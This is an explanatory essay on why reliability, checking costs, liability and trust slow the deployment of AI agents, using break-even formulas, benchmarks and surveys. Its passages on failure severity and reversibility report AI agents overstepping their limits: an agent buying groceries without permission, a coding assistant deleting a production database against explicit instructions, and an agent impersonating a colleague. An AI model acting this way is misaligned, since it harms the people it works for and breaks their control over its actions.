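# Reliability, checking costs, liability and trust as limits on how fast new AI capabilities are deployed

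## The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for

AI systems can often do a task some time before anyone relies on them to do it. Part of the delay is common to any new technology, which may cost too much or not yet be connected to a firm's other software. The rest comes from doubt about the work itself. A mistake may be expensive, finding it may take as long as doing the job by hand, someone will be held responsible for it, and a new system has no track record. How much these doubts slow deployment, meaning real use rather than demonstration, affects whether a sudden jump in what AI can do would change economies suddenly or gradually.

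Suppose an airline tests an AI system for refund requests. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, applies the refund policy, and then pays or declines. In trials it gets nine requests in ten right. The airline then uses it only to draft decisions, and a clerk reads each draft before any money is paid. If the system acted alone on a thousand requests a day, it would get about a hundred wrong. These errors would include undeserved refunds and wrongful refusals, and nothing would distinguish them from the correct decisions.

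The airline is invented, but its caution is reasonable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a system with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". They describe an airline system that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the system failed only on one recognizable kind of booking, the airline could send those bookings to staff and let the system handle the rest. It can't do that when failures are unpredictable. In their simulated customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. OpenAI, which sells the technology, also advises firms in *A practical guide to building agents* to keep a person in charge of sensitive or irreversible actions,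 including large refunds, until they have more confidence in the system.

### Agents, benchmarks and delegation

The refund system is an AI agent built on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write language from huge quantities of text. On its own, the model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as access to a database, a payment system or an email account, and letting it choose which to use, and in what order, until the task is finished. *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains that tools separate an agent from a chatbot because they can change things outside the conversation. An agent that misreads the refund policy can issue a refund the customer isn't owed, whereas a chatbot would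 only give a wrong answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes that developers use to score AI systems. The airline tests above come from a benchmark called τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and may issue refunds, change bookings or process cancellations. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Benchmark scores mostly measure capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability covers how consistently and predictably a system succeeds and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases.

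Delegation means letting a system carry out a task, with or without a person checking the result, and it comes in degrees. The airline could limit its agent to looking up bookings, let it draft decisions for a clerk, let it pay small refunds and pass on large ones, or let it handle everything. Many firms have stopped at the first step. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms in a survey let agents retrieve information but not act on it.

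Banks and payment companies delegate more, though usually with a person checking the work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites the payments company Stripe, which reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written code changes into its software each week after human review, and the bank DBS, whose agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Both deployments are large, but in each, a person would have to miss an agent's mistake before it could do any harm.

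### Capability, product, deployment, general use

"AI can now handle refunds" could mean that a model resolves refund requests in a test (a capability), or that a vendor sells an agent with the connections, permissions and records that an airline needs (a product). It could also mean that an airline uses that product with real customers (deployment), or that most firms that pay refunds now pay them this way (general use). People often mistake news of a capability for news of general use.

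Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study above, draw similar distinctions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides based on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, match the stages to different measures: benchmarks for new methods, "uplift" studies (trials of whether people work better with a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later changes. A record benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how many firms use AI.

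How much people delegate to an AI model appears to depend considerably on the product, even when the model is the same. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, rated how much users left to Claude's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, than in Anthropic's chat products. About two thirds of that difference came from users delegating the same kinds of task more fully. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users run the strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on its Sonnet model. The product may not explain all of that gap, because people who choose Claude Code may be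 readier to delegate.

There is another gap between having a product and trusting it with live work, and *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes it best. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into service or into pilots, and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 such systems. Among the systems for which practitioners answered the question, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team let its agent diagnose faults and write bug reports but not change the running software. Other teams required human approval at critical points, or tested every change in an isolated copy first. The data date from April to November 2025 and lean toward the researchers' professional networks. Agents can now work unaided for much longer, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. But the teams restricted their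 agents deliberately, accepting that this would make them less capable.

Companies can also scale back AI they have already deployed. The pay-later firm Klarna replaced most of its customer-service representatives with AI in 2024, then found that the agents struggled with complex problems and the subtler parts of dealing with people, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Klarna scaled the system down and brought people back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with automated tests but no human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Company practice rarely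 changes by nineteen points in a month. The question combined plans with practice, so some of the drop may reflect changed plans, and some may reflect a different mix of respondents.

General use is the hardest of the four to measure. In a March 2026 study of labor markets, Anthropic compared an estimate of what language models could do in computing and mathematical occupations with how Claude was actually used at work. Language models could in principle speed up 94% of the tasks in those jobs, while Claude's use covered 33%. Anthropic also had not seen anyone use Claude to authorize drug refills and pass prescription information to pharmacies, a task that a model could plausibly speed up.

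The difference between 94% and 33% is only a rough measure of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. The 94% is based on ratings of whether models in early 2023 could double the speed of a task, which is a much lower bar than doing the task alone. The 33% leaves out competitors' products. It also gives only half weight to tasks that people do with Claude's help instead of handing them over, so it would stay well below 94% even if everyone in these jobs used Claude for everything it could speed up. A real gap surely remains after correcting for these problems. Anthropic suggests several causes, including model limitations, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and human verification steps, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

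### Why the gap matters for the speed of AI's effects

A physical invention can wait years for one missing part and then spread quickly once the part exists. Gliders flew in the nineteenth century, but powered flight needed, among other things, an engine that was light enough for its power. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and by 1918 armies were flying thousands of airplanes. Some people expect AI to follow the same pattern. They think the systems lack one or two skills, perhaps the ability to learn on the job as a new employee does, and that AI will be used for whole categories of work soon after a model acquires them. The idea is especially appealing for software because a developer can supply a new version to every customer at once without building factories.

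The delay argument against this expectation is that an abrupt gain in AI capability would take effect gradually. A new skill comes with an unknown rate of failure in real use. Before people hand over work that depends on it, they have to learn how much damage its errors cause, find a way to check it, settle who pays when it goes wrong, and watch it perform for a while. These steps take time even when the skill appeared suddenly.

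If reliability, checking costs, liability and trust slow the deployment of AI, workers, firms and governments would have time to prepare, because they would see a large change coming through its early, limited uses. If these factors don't slow it, a laboratory result could reach mass use before anyone had adjusted to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, but not only because of trust and checking. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also cites the need to build products, change how organizations work, and get through regulation. Someone could accept this wider case and think trust and checking add little to it, or accept that trust and checking cause delays but doubt the wider case.

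### Four limits, and the ordinary reasons for slow adoption

The delay argument rests on four limits, and all of them apply to the airline. One is the harm an error would do, which determines the reliability threshold, the success rate above which the agent is worth using for a given task. The threshold is low for a draft that a clerk will reread anyway and high for a payment that the airline cannot get back.

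Another limit is verification cost, the time, money and expertise needed to check whether work is right. If a clerk needs as long to check an AI agent's draft as to decide the case from scratch, the agent saves no time. Verification cost varies widely between trades. Pan and colleagues note that programmers can run and test code within minutes, whereas a team using agents for insurance work learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

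Liability exposure is the legal and financial loss that a person or firm risks if an AI system makes an error. This loss can exceed the direct cost of the error. For example, an airline that refunds one customer and refuses another in the same circumstances may face a legal claim and bad publicity over a trivial sum. Rabanser and colleagues raise this danger in their own refund example.

The remaining limit is that the agent lacks a track record, a history of observed successes and failures on which the airline could base its trust. Test results can partly substitute for a track record, but the airline can build one only by using the agent, and it will use the agent only where it can tolerate mistakes.

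Price, integration work and habit also slow adoption. They slowed the adoption of spreadsheets and email, though hardly anyone feared that those tools would pay out money by mistake. A thought experiment can separate these factors from the four limits. If the refund agent were free, already connected to every system it needed, and popular with the staff, an airline that still kept the clerk would be responding to one of the four limits. If instead the agent never made a mistake and everyone knew it, the four limits would disappear, but the airline might still delay the purchase because the license was expensive or its booking software was thirty years old.

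When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners about their top priority in developing agents, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Technical concerns thus ranked well above legal ones, though the respondents built agents and were not their firms' lawyers. In the interviews, five of the 20 teams had trouble fitting agents into older systems with their own security and compliance rules, a problem that involves both integration and liability. Upgrades were also difficult because engineers had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behavior. A newer model could break the agent, so some teams kept the old model running beside its replacement. For these teams, the better model required new integration work and lacked the old model's track record.

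## Reliability thresholds: when working most of the time is not enough

Getting nine cases in ten right was not enough for the airline's refund agent to act alone, but it might be plenty for sorting holiday photos. The success rate a job requires depends on how valuable a correct result is, how much harm an error does, and how well the user would do without the system.

Suppose that nobody checks the system's work. Let *b* be the gain from a correct result, *L* the loss from a wrong one, and *v* the value of the best alternative, such as giving the task to a clerk or leaving it undone. If the system is right with probability *p*, its average result per task is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Using it pays when this average exceeds *v*:

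*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *v*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *L*) > *L* + *v*, so the reliability threshold is:

*p* > (*L* + *v*) / (*b* + *L*)

The table shows three jobs in which a correct result is worth 10 and the alternative is worth nothing (*b* = 10, *v* = 0).

| Loss from an error (*L*) | Success rate needed | Average result at 99% success | Average result at 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
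| 10 | 50% | +9.80 | +9.98 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | −0.10 | +8.99 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | −990.10 | −90.01 |

A system that succeeds 99% of the time earns almost the full gain in the top row, falls just short of breaking even in the middle row, and causes ruinous losses in the bottom row. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% makes it worth using for the middle job but still not for the bottom one. A single advance in capability can therefore make a system immediately worth using for some jobs but not others. The rule itself implies no delay, so a new model is worth using from the first day if it clears the threshold for a job and the user knows it does.

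A good alternative raises the reliability threshold. Under the same rule, the highest error rate a user can tolerate is (*b* − *v*)/(*b* + *L*). When an error causes a loss of 1,000, that rate is about one in 100 if the task would otherwise go undone, and about one in 200 if a clerk would otherwise do it for a net value of 5.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves the same rule for a system that must either act or escalate a case to a person. The system should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of a wrong action. If it overestimates or underestimates its accuracy, the average cost rises. In experiments with teams of AI agents, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that the threshold changes with the stakes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a wrong play loses the team a life, the break-even accuracy rose from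 62.1% with five lives to 84.5% with one. In another task, the threshold didn't change for errors that could never trigger the harm.

People rarely know *p* exactly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a cautious user who delegates only if a pessimistic estimate of the error is low enough. Such a user will turn down some systems that would be worth using. The loss also depends on who bears it. In an example from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), delegation can benefit a worker, who saves effort, while harming the institution, which has more at stake. Checking the work also affects whether delegation is worthwhile, because it catches some errors but takes time. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found a robust gap between the accuracy people require of AI in the two settings. The survey couldn't establish the cause, but accountability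 at work is a plausible one.

### Errors over many steps

A refund takes a few steps, while a software project may take hundreds. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error spoils the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, the system would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

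The same arithmetic also means that a small gain in accuracy could make a model much more useful on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is now its accuracy per step. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a short test, but it increases the length of task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

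These calculations hold only if each step is equally likely to fail whatever happened before, and the system never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, and one, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

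A task's length may itself cause errors. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two openly available reasoning models the same opening steps as part of a shorter task and a longer one. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps, largely because the longer version came with more material to read.

Recovering from errors can make an agent much more reliable. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without a permanent failure. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of noticing and repairing an error, about 60% do.

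Real agents recover much better from errors when something alerts them to the problem. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), every agent that began to starve eventually found food, but agents often skipped later steps of a plan when no error message prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) returned computer-using agents to situations that their own mistakes had created. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Most of the failures came from wrong decisions that produced no on-screen warning. Newer models have replaced both, but they probably still have some difficulty noticing silent errors.

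Agents also sometimes ignore the warnings they have. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Errors may be easier to fix on easy tasks, so recovery probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review, concludes that self-correction without an outside signal does not reliably help and can make answers worse. An agent therefore has the best chance of escaping the 37% when a mistake produces a visible signal, such as a failed software test, and the agent can still undo it.

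Engineers can also build error correction into the system. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes more than a million moves with 20 disks. They made a separate call to the model for each move, sampled several answers, and accepted one only when it led every rival by three votes. They also threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long, which tended to be wrong. By their formula, if the model gets a step right 99% of the time, voting cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which raises the chance of completing 100 such steps from 37% to about 99.99%. Voting works only if the errors are largely independent, since a mistake that most of the samples share will win. The puzzle also has a known strategy and splits into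 tiny steps that each have one right answer, which is true of few jobs.

Results on whole tasks don't show which of these effects is strongest. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon at a given success rate, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at that rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work that a task requires. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) it was a quarter to a sixth. The gap is wider for some later models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, both with wide margins of error.

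In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the idea that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the rate falls as the task proceeds. Zhao showed that the data cannot support this conclusion either. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the average failure rate falls even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

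This dispute matters most for jobs with high thresholds. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Ord therefore called such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A firm that needs 99% reliability on long tasks has to find out for itself whether a model provides it.

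### What a success rate leaves out

A system that always fails on a recognizable tenth of tasks can be worth more than one that fails on an unpredictable hundredth, because users can withhold the tasks it would fail. In the middle job from the table, a success is worth 10 and an error costs 1,000. The first system would earn an average of 9 per task with the bad tenth withheld, while the second would lose 0.10. If an error cost only 10, the second system would be better, earning 9.80 against 9. The first system is better only when an error costs more than 90.

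The break-even rule therefore applies separately to each group of tasks that a user can tell apart in advance. An average success rate can hide these groups. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognize the third on which it always succeeded could delegate those tasks, even though the overall success rate was only about 50%.

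Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues recount two incidents from 2025. OpenAI's Operator agent, asked only to find cheap eggs, bought groceries for $31.43 without permission, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. A success rate counts each as one failure. To account for severity, a user can multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results. Suppose each success earns $10. A system that fails one time in ten, losing $1 each time, earns $8.90 per task on average. A system that fails one time in a thousand, losing $100,000 each time, loses about $90 per task. Even this average overstates the system's value if a single failure could bankrupt the firm, because the firm would then miss all later gains. Safety engineers therefore set limits on the worst failures,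 such as aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The loss is smaller if someone can reverse the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can remedy only at a cost, and those that nobody can remedy. For an airline's agent, these might be looking up a booking, changing a seat, paying a refund and leaking a passenger's address. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds that the practical question is often whether recovery fits within an acceptable budget. An action that takes a month to undo is reversible only in theory. An action's class can also change with circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested recovery with files, databases and web browsers, and found that it depended on whether the earlier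 state had been saved and on what had changed since.

The threshold can be considerably lower when errors can be reversed. Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 if it stands but 20 if someone notices it in time, which happens in 95% of cases. The average loss per error is then 69, 50 of which comes from the 5% of errors that nobody notices in time. The threshold drops from 99.0% to about 87%.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose mistake would have been harder to reverse than it looked. In a simulated company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and resetting the agent would have undone neither. Restoring the agent's earlier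 state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. Repeating an action can also do harm, such as refunding a customer twice. In UndoBench, a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's outside effects in 53% of trials.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where saved versions make changes easy to undo. The share may also be small because people keep irreversible work away from agents, so irreversibility could still be a serious obstacle to deployment.

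For some tasks, a system can fail nearly every time and still be valuable. A chemist seeking a drug candidate or a mathematician seeking a proof may need only one success. A system that succeeds in 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and a 99.3% chance in 500. If a success is worth 100,000 times the cost of a failed try, the break-even success rate is about 0.001%. But the user must be able to recognize a success. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while a drug candidate needs laboratory tests and then trials in patients, so each false lead costs much more. Extra tries are also useless on problems the system can never solve, like the one-third of METR's tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

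### Should the bar be the human error rate?

Where a person already does the job, the break-even rule has a human comparison built in. Let *h* be the person's success rate and *w* the extra amount that the person costs per task. Putting the value of the person's work in place of *v* turns the rule into:

*p* > *h* − *w*/(*b* + *L*)

A cheaper system can be worth using even if it makes more errors than a person, but the acceptable gap shrinks as errors become more costly. If the system saves 5 per task and a success is worth 10, its success rate can be 25 percentage points lower than the person's when an error costs 10, but only half a point lower when an error costs 1,000.

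*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this calculation for an experiment with consultants on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 24.5 more errors per hundred answers, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than about 47 minutes of work, and few clients would value it so low.

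An absolute target avoids the comparison with people, so engineers have a fixed number to design for and don't have to choose which people to use as the standard. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* takes this approach, starting from the risk limits that European railways use. But a target that is too strict can keep out a system that is safer than the people it would replace. A target of zero missed cases has a worse flaw, because an AI can meet it by declaring everyone sick, as Rasmus Arvidsson, a researcher on a Swedish survey about medical AI, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

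Many people want machines to do better than humans. In the spring 2025 Swedish survey, physicians and the public both wanted medical AI to be more accurate than current care, and many members of the public wanted it to miss nothing. Nearly two thirds of the German surgeons surveyed in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI that screens for disease to at least match a specialist with 10 to 15 years of experience, and they were stricter about treatment decisions. Claims Journal (2018) reported a study in which the public would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human drivers.

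For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues polled staff in their own hospital department in Copenhagen after a new AI system misread its first patient's knee X-ray. The 44 staff members in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of such readings by people but only 6.8% by AI. In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee images, and the AI had been wrong on 13%. The staff therefore wanted the AI to meet a standard that their human colleagues would probably not have met. The poll was small and informal, but chance does not easily explain the difference between the error rates staff would accept from people and from AI.

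How reliable people say AI must be depends on how researchers ask. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked patients to rank combinations of features instead of naming an acceptable error rate. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision. In a hiring study described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people found AI less problematic if they had first thought about bias in human recruiters. People may hold AI to a higher standard partly because they forget how often humans make mistakes.

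There are still good reasons to hold AI to a stricter standard. An AI with a blind spot could harm patients in every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist with the same blind spot harms only their own patients. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this danger. An AI may also make unfamiliar mistakes that existing safeguards don't catch. And its true error rate is uncertain at first, so a hospital has reason to demand a margin of safety, which should shrink as evidence accumulates.

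Public reactions, even unfair ones, can also justify a firm in holding AI to a stricter bar. Research described by Cambridge Judge Business School found that people hold a hospital more responsible, and are more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved in an error. In four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), an AI's mistake damaged people's view of other systems more than a comparable human mistake did. Both reactions increase *L*. If an error costs 1,000 when a person makes it and 3,000 when a machine does, the machine's threshold in the middle job rises from 99.0% to 99.7%.

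The main argument against a stricter bar is that human errors keep causing harm while the AI is held back. If human readers get 12% of knee images wrong and a hospital rejects an AI that gets 8% wrong because its staff insist on 6.8%, four more patients in every hundred receive a wrong reading. Even an AI that is slightly worse than a specialist may help where specialists are scarce. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), which reports the Swedish survey, notes that modest accuracy can be valuable if it eases workloads or widens access to care. A specialist's error rate is the wrong benchmark for patients who would otherwise wait months for a reading or never get one.

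## How reliable AI systems are, and how that is measured

A company that knows what success rate a job requires still has to find out whether a particular AI system reaches it. Published benchmark scores often come from a single attempt at each task, so they give only a rough average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran agents on the same tasks repeatedly, under slightly different conditions, and recorded how much the results varied. METR instead measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

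### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues took their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control. Engineers in these fields look for the same four properties, which the researchers turned into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Meaning | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time it does a task | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome; whether they use the same kinds of action; whether the actions come in the same order; how much time and cost vary |
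| Robustness | Faults and small changes do little damage | Accuracy when tools fail; accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change; accuracy when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence helps a user anticipate failures | Calibration (an agent that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time); discrimination (right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones); the Brier score, which combines the two |
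| Safety | Failures do limited harm | How often the agent breaks a rule; how severe the violations are |

The researchers tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. One benchmark was the set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its data, and made its tools fail 20% of the time. The agent rated its confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

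The researchers designed the metrics to be separate from accuracy. Robustness, for instance, is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets the same score as one that drops from 50% to 45%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers who run a task several times can report the results in two very different ways. One measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. The other, pass^*k*, is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

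pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

A single run of a benchmark would not distinguish between two agents that each have an average success rate of 80%, even if one is much more consistent than the other. Suppose the first agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. In five tries at a task, it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but all five times only 33% of the time. The second agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 80% on both measures.

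Pass@*k* measures how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it is the better guide for a mathematician seeking a proof. An airline paying refunds needs every attempt to succeed, which is what pass^*k* measures. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model they tested, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They also cite a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers.

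### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied 18 months of releases and found that accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability, the average of their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They left safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare but severe violation. The conference version of their paper covers 15 models over about two years, with the same result.

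Newer models broke fewer rules than older ones, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rates. But on the GAIA benchmark, most newer models were worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Such an agent may correctly estimate that it gets 70% of tasks right, yet give its user no way to find the other 30%. Agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

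Twenty-six airline tasks is a small sample, and the newest models in the preprint are now about a year old. The researchers also tested only one way of connecting the models to tools for each benchmark, and different software around the same model might make it more reliable.

Their published formula for consistency may also account for part of the lag. Each run either succeeds or fails, and with five runs the formula gives the same low score to any task with mixed results. An agent that improves from one success in five to four becomes far more accurate, but its outcome consistency doesn't improve until it succeeds all five times. An airline might reasonably want a standard this strict, but the measure will miss much of the progress toward it.

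### METR's time horizons

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the human completion times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

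A two-hour horizon refers to the time that METR's professionals need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The professionals start each task without background, as a freelancer would, and probably take longer than someone who knows the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. METR's original tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements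 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the results in November in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress has continued on tasks that a computer can score. Earlier that month, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

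Statisticians and bloggers have tested how reliable METR's time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong.

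A more basic problem is that equal increases in a time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability can also raise a model's horizon from two minutes to 30, making its progress look sudden.

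### Judgment and real work

Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models are improving at this second task, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This method is harder to use when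 nobody can quickly or clearly tell whether a result is good.

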